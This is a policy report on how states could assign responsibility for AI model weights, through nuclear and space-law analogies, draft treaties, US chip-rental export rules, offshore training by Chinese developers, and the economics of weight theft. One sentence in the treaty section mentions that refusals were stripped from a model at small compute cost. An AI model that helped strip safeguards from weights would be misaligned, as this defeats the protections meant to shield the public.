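Some treaties already assign responsibility for dangerous objects. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model text for these safeguards agreements.

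A state that plans to export more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before preparing it for shipment. One effective kilogram is 1 kilogram of plutonium or, for example, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. The notice includes the destination and the point at which the recipient state becomes responsible for the material. The two states choose that point, which can't be later than the material's arrival. A country isn't responsible merely because the material crosses its territory. If a state suspects a loss on the way, it must send the IAEA a special report.

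Responsibility here means accounting for the material, not paying for harm. For a licensed copy of Heron, A and C could agree that C becomes responsible once the host confirms that the file has arrived intact. Countries whose cables carried the data would have no duties.

But the rule assumes that an export reduces the exporter's stock. If A has 10 kilograms of plutonium and sends 4 to C, A must account for 6 and C for 4. When A sends Heron to C, A keeps a copy, and the host in C may make three backups. A treaty on weights would have to leave A responsible for its own copies and make C report every copy made after arrival.

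Theft causes a bigger problem. Under INFCIRC/153, a state records stolen nuclear material as a decrease in its stock. If the state doesn't know about the theft, a physical count can still show that some is missing.

| Check after an unnoticed theft | Plutonium | Heron's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the records | 10 kg | 1 copy |
| Amount in the store | 6 kg | 1 copy |
| Unaccounted for | 4 kg | Nothing |

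An inspector who counted the copies in C would find nothing wrong. The stolen copy in F would be in nobody's accounts, and F never agreed to take responsibility for it. The rule was meant for shipments that both governments know about, though one could argue that it made F responsible when the file reached its destination.

Two other nuclear treaty rules may be more useful for weights. *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* requires one state to obtain assurances that material will be protected in transport, and the exporter and importer can agree that the importer will obtain them. A similar rule would require someone to check C's security before A sent the file. Separate treaties make the operator of a nuclear installation liable for some accidents in transit, including on shipments to countries outside those treaties, according to WNTI's *Nuclear Liability in Transport*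 (2026), an industry guide. If Heron's developer faced similar liability, it would have a reason to be careful about sending weights to a state that hadn't joined.

### Liability for space objects

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a UN treaty on damage from space objects, responsibility stays with the launching state, meaning any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if it did nothing wrong, but for damage in space only if it was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

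Training the model is probably the nearest equivalent of a launch. If the licensed copy in C caused harm in D, A would have to compensate D, even if the host had altered the copy. D's government wouldn't need to work out which company had failed. But C would have less reason to guard the copy, so A would want a separate agreement requiring C to repay A for harm caused by careless hosting.

The same rule covers the stolen copy. Theft doesn't make F the launching state, so A would still have to pay, and victims could claim from a solvent government. This is an advantage over the nuclear handover rule, under which nobody is liable for the stolen copy.

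But copying makes the cost hard to limit. A satellite can fall only once, while thieves can make a thousand copies of Heron and use them for years, and A would be liable for every copy without being able to control any. Victims would also find it harder to prove that Heron caused the damage than that falling debris did, especially if someone had merged Heron with another model.

A state with unlimited liability would probably forbid its developers to publish weights, and a small state might refuse to host developers at all. A cap on compensation would make both reactions less likely. States could also limit liability to copies lost through poor security, but victims would then have to prove carelessness. The space rule doesn't require that proof for damage on the ground.

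### What draft treaties do about weights

Researchers have also drafted treaties for AI itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) used ideas from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that fears superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, will cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10^22. It would also require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility.

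None of the draft's 15 articles regulates the transfer of weights between countries. Scher and colleagues don't think it is feasible to stop people using models whose weights are already public, so they would instead limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. This limit would prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards. Removing refusals in the earlier example took 6 × 10^18 operations, less than 0.01% of the limit, and wouldn't need approval.

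The chip rules would still affect anyone who wanted to run a very large model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, while the download of Kimi K3 is about 1,560 gigabytes. Holding the whole model in memory would therefore require more than sixteen H100s, and so a monitored facility, although a compressed version might fit outside one. Inspectors would be checking for banned training rather than stolen weights.

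The draft does cover weights in its inspection rules. For an approved training run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model saved during training and for the finished model. Member states would need the owner's agreement to access a model they hadn't trained. The technical body would need very good security, since it could hold copies of models from many countries.

The most useful clause for sharing responsibility bars members from funding, hosting, supervising or publishing prohibited research, or supplying controlled chips for it. Scher and colleagues listed so many acts because a project can be spread over several countries. A company in one country might hire an employee in another who operates chips in a third, and each state would have to stop the part within its jurisdiction.

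A similar clause for weights would make A answer for sending a copy without permission, C for hosting it carelessly and F for letting someone run a stolen one. These duties depend on what people do with a copy, so they would apply to every new copy without a handover between states. They still wouldn't bind F if it hadn't joined.

MIRI's draft puts much more pressure on outsiders than certification would. Outsiders couldn't normally buy AI chips from members, and a state that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members wouldn't have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others. As a last resort, those measures include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing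 that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, but that argument is much weaker for a stolen copy of a present-day model.

The draft treaty's writers admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, by one of those writers, uses arms control to show that states have done similar things before, but doesn't claim that this treaty would be easy.

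### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to much less. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, The Straits Times). The White House announced on 25 September that they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round due in November. But the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

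Neither government explained at the time what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it (VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several triggers, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, but none was a theft of weights.

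A theft could fit Bessent's description if the model was dangerous enough. But the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. California's SB 53 wouldn't require companies to report most thefts of weights. Washington might also hesitate to tell Beijing that a powerful model had been stolen, especially if it suspected Chinese hackers. On 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which China denied. The channel would be more useful if a criminal gang had the weights, since both governments would then want to stop it.

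So the channel may help the two governments warn each other, but they haven't agreed who must guard a copy, look for it or pay for the harm it causes.

### Verification, sovereignty and unequal access

Any treaty on model weights would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't establish how many copies exist. Gomes argues that export controls work reasonably well for traceable physical objects, but that weights are more like encryption than centrifuges. Supporters of a treaty reply that inspectors can monitor chips instead. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips.

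An international agreement is a good way to control large training runs but a weak way to control copies. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and someone with a stolen model may need only one server. They also estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Technical tracing might identify some copies, but inspectors would do better to check security before a theft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly treats better security at AI companies as a way to make a later agreement easier to verify. It accepts that research methods are harder to protect, because a secret may be one small idea.

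Governments may also object to foreign inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, a training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Certification would be easier to accept because each state's own regulator would visit the developers. A compromise could follow IAEA practice, which lets a state object to a particular inspector, send officials to accompany an inspection and keep sensitive design information on its own premises. Inspectors could examine the locks, logs and encryption at Heron's data centre without taking the weights away.

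Military use is a harder problem for sovereignty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur in the AI laws of the countries it covers, and that governments often do not publish their military rules. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out because they expect arms control to take longer and because companies lead development. INFCIRC/153 requires a state to tell the IAEA when it moves nuclear material to a permitted military use, and how much. A state could promise the same for weights, but nobody could check by counting what was left. If C's army copied Heron, the civilian copy would still be in its registered place, and the military copy would be outside the system.

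Poorer countries have reason to fear that a treaty would make their dependence permanent. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how the Diffusion Rule had already sorted countries into three tiers. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, each with a veto, and the council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other member countries. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without these two countries and that other members would gain security and access to chips. Trager and colleagues offer more by proposing board seats for states without leading AI companies and a body to share safe AI technology and its benefits.

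Access is a good reason to join only if a country can rely on it, and the June 2026 order on Fable 5 made no exception for allies. A treaty could require members to give notice and reasons before cutting off another member, with a right of appeal and an exception for emergencies. But powerful states would have to accept limits on their own export controls.

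## Do rules change where models are trained and stored?

Advocates of common international rules assume that companies will otherwise move to whichever country has the lightest rules. Critics of export controls assume the same when they warn that restrictions push activity abroad. In recent years, AI companies have sometimes moved a training run across borders, sometimes a headquarters, and sometimes only a customer account.

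If A started to require a licence for exporting weights, Heron's developer could train its next model in F and remain an A company, move its legal home to F and keep training in A, or change neither and stop selling in D. These moves affect responsibility differently. Showing that A's rule caused any of them would require ruling out ordinary reasons, such as cheaper electricity or a shortage of chips.

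### Training in South-East Asia

In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

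They flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. The weights were much easier to move. If the results came to 400 gigabytes and the connection ran at 100 megabits per second, the two transfers would have taken:

- 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia: 640 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 6.4 million seconds, or 74 days
- 400 gigabytes of results to China: 3.2 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours

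A customs officer who searched luggage might have found the training data, but the developer could have sent the finished model home overnight.

The developer, which stayed in China, first rented from the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check more closely who was using their chips, the data centre asked the developer to rent through a Malaysian company instead, which they thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. This is good evidence that the checks changed the company used for the rental, but not the chips, the data centre or the real customer.

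Malaysia's government said it was looking into the story (AFP, in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). In July 2025, the government began requiring permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). The permits cover chips, so they wouldn't have stopped engineers from bringing data in and taking weights out.

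Much larger companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were also training their latest models in South-East Asia, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times (*China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, in The Irish Times, 2025). They said the practice increased steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The timing suggests that the restriction caused part of the increase, but it can't have started the practice, because the developer with the hard drives was already renting in Malaysia nine months earlier.

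Some of the growth has other causes. Alibaba and ByteDance also use data centres in the region to serve customers outside China. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the power used by computing equipment grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, so many projects moved to Johor, regardless of who their customers were.

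DeepSeek faced the same American controls as Alibaba but trained its models in China. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect and was working with Huawei on Chinese ones. One company can't prove much, but this suggests that developers went abroad to get chips and stayed in China if they had enough. Chinese law also kept some training in the country. Companies can't take private data abroad, so when a Chinese client wants a model adjusted to its own records, the work has to be done in China.

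These developers' conduct is strong evidence that controls on chips change where companies train. But none of them seems to have been avoiding a rule about weights, so companies might move much less if a country regulated only weights.

### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

The best-known claim about offshore training concerns Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Chiacu, Reuters). He did not say in that passage which models. Others repeated the claim with more certainty, and OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* reports that Kratsios said Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand.

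The evidence about the type of chip is better. OODA Loop also cites three people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell generation, to which the GB300 belongs. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in models from four Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Neither finding can confirm where the chips were, because a Blackwell chip does the same arithmetic in any country.

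Later documents don't settle where K3 was trained either. Filings with Beijing regulators appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes them (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The contracts date from August 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, and Moonshot had already released K3 in July. BIS opened an investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Thailand is a plausible location for at least some of K3's training, but US officials have published no proof.

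Moonshot also looked for Blackwell chips in Europe, by one account in groups of 8,000 or more. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) cites two sources who said it mainly wanted them to answer users' requests, and a third who also knew of interest in training. None said that Moonshot had signed a deal. Serving users from Europe would have meant placing a copy of the weights there, even if all the training took place in Asia.

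### The rule of 19 November 2026

American controls had left the legal position of rented chips unclear. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As an article in The National Law Review (2026) explains, the rule didn't expressly state whether a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company held them "for" that company. Many businesses assumed the restriction didn't cover chips rented out this way. One data centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the arrangement was "legally compliant".

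Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies from certain places. These are Macau and 22 states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around controls on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

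The rule assigns a company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese wherever it rents, even if all its staff and directors are Singaporean.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

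- 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP
- 12 million ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold

Newer chips reach it sooner. The National Law Review article gives 334 for the B200 and 223 for the B300.

This is small compared with what a leading model needs. Assume that each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that a developer wants to match the most heavily trained Chinese models, at about 2 × 10^25 operations:

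- 758 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second
- 2 × 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 67 million seconds, or just over two years

A Chinese company can therefore stay below the threshold and still rent enough chips to adjust a model or serve a modest number of users, but it would struggle to train a competitive model. It can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between two sites, because data centres that share work over a network are counted together.

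The table applies the new control to four invented customers, each of whose identity the chip supplier knows.

| Customer and rental | Does the remote-access control apply? |
|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes, because the parent is Chinese |
| Malaysian-owned company rents the same 1,000 H100s | No |
| Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Germany | No, unless linked sites take it over the threshold |
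| Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No, because the rule covers only data centres abroad |

The last row shows an odd result for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that officials will clarify the rule.

The control can also apply to chips that a data centre already has. If a Thai operator with only local customers decided next year to rent 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese group, it would need BIS's permission for the change of use, as another article in The National Law Review (2026) points out. Chip suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

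A separate part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. It exempts buyers with an American parent if the exporter files monthly reports. If a Malaysian company and an American one ordered the same chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor, only the Malaysian company's order would need a licence.

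Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese-owned customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS will decide applications case by case, and operators without a licence risk losing future shipments.

BIS also now says its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, where a Chinese-owned company was the main user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". If BIS is right, some companies that trained models in Malaysia were breaking the rule when they thought they had found a way around it.

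### Weights trained on licensed chips

The November rule controls chips and their use but doesn't restrict the trained weights. If a Chinese developer got permission to train a model in Indonesia, this rule wouldn't stop it from taking the finished model back to China.

BIS had gone further in a rule on chip sales to China, which it published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies that the sale meets a list of conditions. One condition is that, if the Chinese recipient rents computing power to others, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to an end user the licence application didn't disclose, "or without authorization from BIS". The recipient and its customers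 must also not give military users or certain other prohibited parties access to algorithms trained on the chips.

Suppose a cloud company in Beijing receives H200s under such a licence and a start-up rents them to train a model. The start-up would need US permission to send the weights to a hospital in Brazil that the licence application didn't mention, even though the start-up, the chips and the hospital are all outside the United States. The US claims jurisdiction because of the hardware used in training, as it did in the Diffusion Rule's control on foreign-trained models.

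The wording leaves some doubt about whether a transfer to a disclosed customer also needs separate authorisation. Publishing the weights would presumably break the January condition unless BIS agreed, since nobody could list every future downloader on an application. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, but this condition does not. The condition doesn't apply if the Chinese buyer uses the chips only for its own work, so a developer that plans to publish has a reason to buy chips instead of renting them.

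The January terms also gave Chinese groups a reason to keep their chips in China. BIS still presumed that it would refuse licences for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Alibaba, for example, might get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou, but its Singapore subsidiary would probably be refused one for the same chips.

The terms have probably had little effect on where companies train. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Nvidia said in November it was no longer shipping the H200 and some other chips. The terms would also be hard to enforce, because an American exporter would have to rely on its Chinese customer to report what renters did with their files.

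### What companies did before and after the November rule

The prospect of a rule can increase the activity it is meant to stop, at least for a while, as companies act before it takes effect. In January 2025 a Malaysian investor put $5 million into a fund that bought AI servers for rental, and he told Huang and Lin that its managers wanted to move fast before the rules tightened. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted curbs on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand (Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*). In early November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made new restrictions more likely, some Chinese companies contacted foreign data centres about reserving capacity, as Reuters reported in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

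Since the rule came out, much of the reported movement has been back towards China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, four people told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, The Straits Times). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half of its budget for renting and buying them. The companies haven't settled the amounts because they don't know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease on B300 chips in Indonesia, according to Huxiu.

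Nvidia also paused server shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply (Financial Times, cited in The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*). Data centres in Asia began offering spare capacity to American customers. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but it had already been falling during October, before the rule (The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*). The rule therefore probably caused at most part of the drop.

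Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were also exploring the use of data centres in the United States and Europe, through local entities without obvious links to China (*China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, carried in Hindustan Times). The insiders thought this would be risky and that large enough clusters would be hard to find. It isn't clear that any company has trained a model this way.

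Developers don't seem able to avoid the rule's effects simply by switching to another country. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced computing power to work with and that training its next models would probably take longer. Chinese chipmakers can't yet make up the difference. Z.ai's next flagship model was already behind schedule in November, and one source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both sources were forecasting, and the companies still had until February to seek licences through their data centres.

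The size of the effect also depends on how much of China's computing power is abroad. ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented overseas chips made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what China could use to train the most advanced models. In April it had estimated more than a third of the total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026. Because these estimates differ so much, people could still disagree about how much the rule had achieved even if it ended overseas rentals completely.

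### Selling to subsidiaries in Singapore

Chinese groups can use American models without renting chips. OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report that the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, discusses in an article on lessons from spyware. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely links to the Chinese military. The list restricts the Pentagon's purchases, but it doesn't stop American companies from selling a model's answers to the subsidiaries.

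Only the service crossed the border in these cases, so the American companies could still close an account. OpenAI suspended users connected to Alibaba in the summer of 2026 because it suspected distillation.

The subsidiaries may also have ordinary reasons to be in Singapore, where the three groups have customers and staff. A parent could use a subsidiary to get access it couldn't get directly, but a contract alone doesn't show that it did. Much depends on the seller's policy. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong if customers don't distil its models, while OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms.

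The US government could extend the parent test from chips to model services. That would stop a corporate group from getting access merely by opening an office in Singapore, but it would also cut off a Singaporean accountant who works for Alibaba and uses a model to check invoices.

### Manus and the sale to Meta

The company behind Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, taking some of its staff and cutting many jobs in China. Its Chinese founders had launched Manus that March as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with several steps, such as researching and booking a trip. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025. In 2026 the Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

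American rules probably contributed to the move, which also brought the founders closer to foreign customers and investors. Manus had raised money from a US venture capital firm while Washington was restricting American investment in Chinese AI. It also relied heavily on other companies' models, including Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Manus had no frontier model of its own and so had few valuable weights to relocate, which makes the case weak evidence about where developers would store such weights.

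The Manus case is better evidence about whether a company can escape the authority of the state where it began. Manus had a Singapore headquarters and an American buyer, but its founders were Chinese citizens and its team had developed much of the technology in China. Beijing used those links to stop the sale. A developer thinking of leaving a country would have to consider whether that country will still claim authority over people and technology that started there.

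### Licences that exclude Europeans

Some developers have responded to European law by restricting their licences, without moving where they train or store models. In September 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images. The licence for these versions gives no rights to people who live in the European Union or to companies with their main place of business there, although they may use products that others build with the models. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

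The AI Act explains only part of this. In 2024, Meta complained mainly that it was unclear whether EU privacy law let it train on Europeans' posts and photos. Tencent also excludes the United Kingdom, which had no law like the EU's on general-purpose models, so Tencent was presumably worried about other things as well, perhaps privacy or copyright.

The exclusions haven't kept the files out of Europe. Other users put copies of Meta's models on public repositories without its access form, and someone in Paris could download one as easily as someone in Boston. No reliable count exists of how many Europeans did. A careful European company would still avoid the models because it has no licence to use them, while a hobbyist might not read the terms. In these cases the rules seem to have changed who could lawfully use a copy much more than where copies went.

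### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council article compares AI companies with makers of spyware, software that secretly collects information from someone's phone or computer. In 2013 the dozens of countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers exports of arms and sensitive technology, agreed to add spyware to their control lists. Some states never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project, which maps the industry from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, came under export controls and then used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

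The rentals in Malaysia look similar, down to the new company in Kuala Lumpur. The comparison also suggests that officials should look at owners and key staff as well as company names. The November rule partly does this with its parent test.

Frontier developers are less mobile than spyware vendors, though. A spyware company can work from an ordinary office with a few dozen engineers, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, and few countries have enough of them. That helps explain why Chinese companies shifted spending towards domestic chips in November instead of quickly finding another country to replace Malaysia. The comparison probably understates how easily finished weights can move, because anyone can send a copy abroad without opening an office there.

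The spyware evidence is also about vendors that stayed in business and moved. It doesn't include how many others obeyed the controls, lost customers or closed, so it can't show what share of the trade the rules displaced.

### China's draft and the incentive to publish early

Chinese developers may soon need a licence to send the weights of the largest models abroad, under the draft catalogue of October 2026. They already have to register such exports. They could adapt to the draft rule in at least two ways.

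A developer could publish a large model before the catalogue becomes final, since the draft doesn't require a licence for technology that is already public. It could also keep a large version for China and offer foreign customers another with fewer than two trillion parameters and no sensitive Chinese data in its training. The foreign version would also have to stay out of the draft's top-ten category, which might make it less attractive to buyers.

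Both are predictions based on the draft's wording. Even a burst of open releases this winter would be hard to interpret, because Chinese developers were already publishing large models before October and compete to release first. Better evidence would be a developer moving an announced release date forward, or a series of foreign versions with just under two trillion parameters.

Training abroad might once have been another way to adapt. A developer that made its weights in Malaysia and kept them there could argue that they had never been exported from China, though it would still have to export its code and training methods, which the draft also covers. The American rule now makes training abroad much harder. A developer that moves its training back to China because of that rule may then need the Chinese government's permission to export the finished model.

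## Do restrictions provoke unauthorised copying?

A company that can't lawfully get a model may do without it, choose another, or take a copy anyway. Critics of export controls often warn that when a restriction makes lawful access harder or impossible, some people who would otherwise have used the model lawfully will steal its weights, leak them or distil it.

The words "would otherwise" make the claim hard to test. If a spy agency already planned to steal Heron when A passed its export law, the law didn't provoke the theft, even if the theft came a month later. Distillation matters here because it can give a developer some of what a stolen file would, although it isn't unauthorised copying.

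### When copying without permission pays

Anyone who wants a model can compare four options: lawful access, an unauthorised copy, a substitute, or going without. The unauthorised copy is the best choice if:

value of the copy − cost of getting it − expected penalty > value of the best alternative

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. The value of each alternative is its benefit minus its cost.

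A stolen copy of Heron would be worth $60 million to an invented company in F, which could change the model freely and use it unmonitored. The theft would cost $15 million and carry a 20% chance of a $100 million penalty, or $20 million on average. Lawful access would be worth $40 million after fees, and an open model $20 million.

| Option ($ million) | No rule | Access ban | Access ban and better security |
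|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | 40 | Not available | Not available |
| Stolen copy | 60 − 15 − 20 = 25 | 25 | 60 − 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Open model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Going without | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Lawful access | Theft | Open model |

With the ban alone, theft is the company's best choice by $5 million. If A also requires the developer to improve its security, and this doubles the cost of the theft, the company chooses the open model instead. Even without the extra security, the company would choose a better open model over theft if it were worth $30 million instead of $20 million. Chip controls can also help by making a stolen copy less useful. If the company could get only enough servers to earn $45 million from Heron, theft would be worth $10 million.

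A ban can also strengthen the incentive to steal a model's weights. When nobody in F can buy access, someone with a stolen copy can sell the service to every company there, so the copy is worth more. The expected penalty may also fall, because a company under a total ban has no access to lose if it breaks the rules, whereas a lawful customer does. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, predicts that broad restrictions may weaken the incentive to comply, but offers no data.

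Many users have a good substitute and never consider theft. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 had the abilities that had alarmed officials, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus opinion article.

Others turned to open models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat two releases as responses to the American order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model any business could download and run, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. But training a large model takes longer than that, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. They also cite the rise of Chinese open models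 on OpenRouter from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, but most of that growth presumably came before June. Everything they describe is lawful substitution, not unauthorised copying.

### How extra copies raise the risk

Rules can also change the number of organisations that hold the weights. Suppose Heron's developer keeps the only copy and has a 1% chance of losing it in any year. Ten countries then start to fear that A will cut them off, and each insists on having a copy with a local host. Each host has a 2% yearly chance of losing its copy. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

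- Developer alone: 1 − 0.99 = 1%
- Developer and ten hosts: 1 − 0.99 × 0.98^10 ≈ 19%

Over five years the chance rises from about 5% with the developer alone to about 65% with the hosts.

The losses probably wouldn't be independent, since the hosts might all run the same software and one flaw could expose every copy. In the extreme case, either all ten hosts lose their copies in the same year or none does, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. A mixed case is more realistic. If each host has a 1% risk of its own and all ten share another 1% risk, each still has a total risk of about 2%, and the chance of a loss somewhere is about 11%.

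Shared weaknesses make a loss less likely in any given year because they concentrate the losses in fewer years, while the average number of copies lost stays at about 0.21 a year. Unlike with physical goods, ten thefts at once are hardly any worse than one, because a thief with one copy of the weights can make nine more. The lower chance of a loss assumes that each host's own risk stays at 2%. If a password stolen from one host also opened the others, every host's risk would go up, and the chance of a loss somewhere could rise too.

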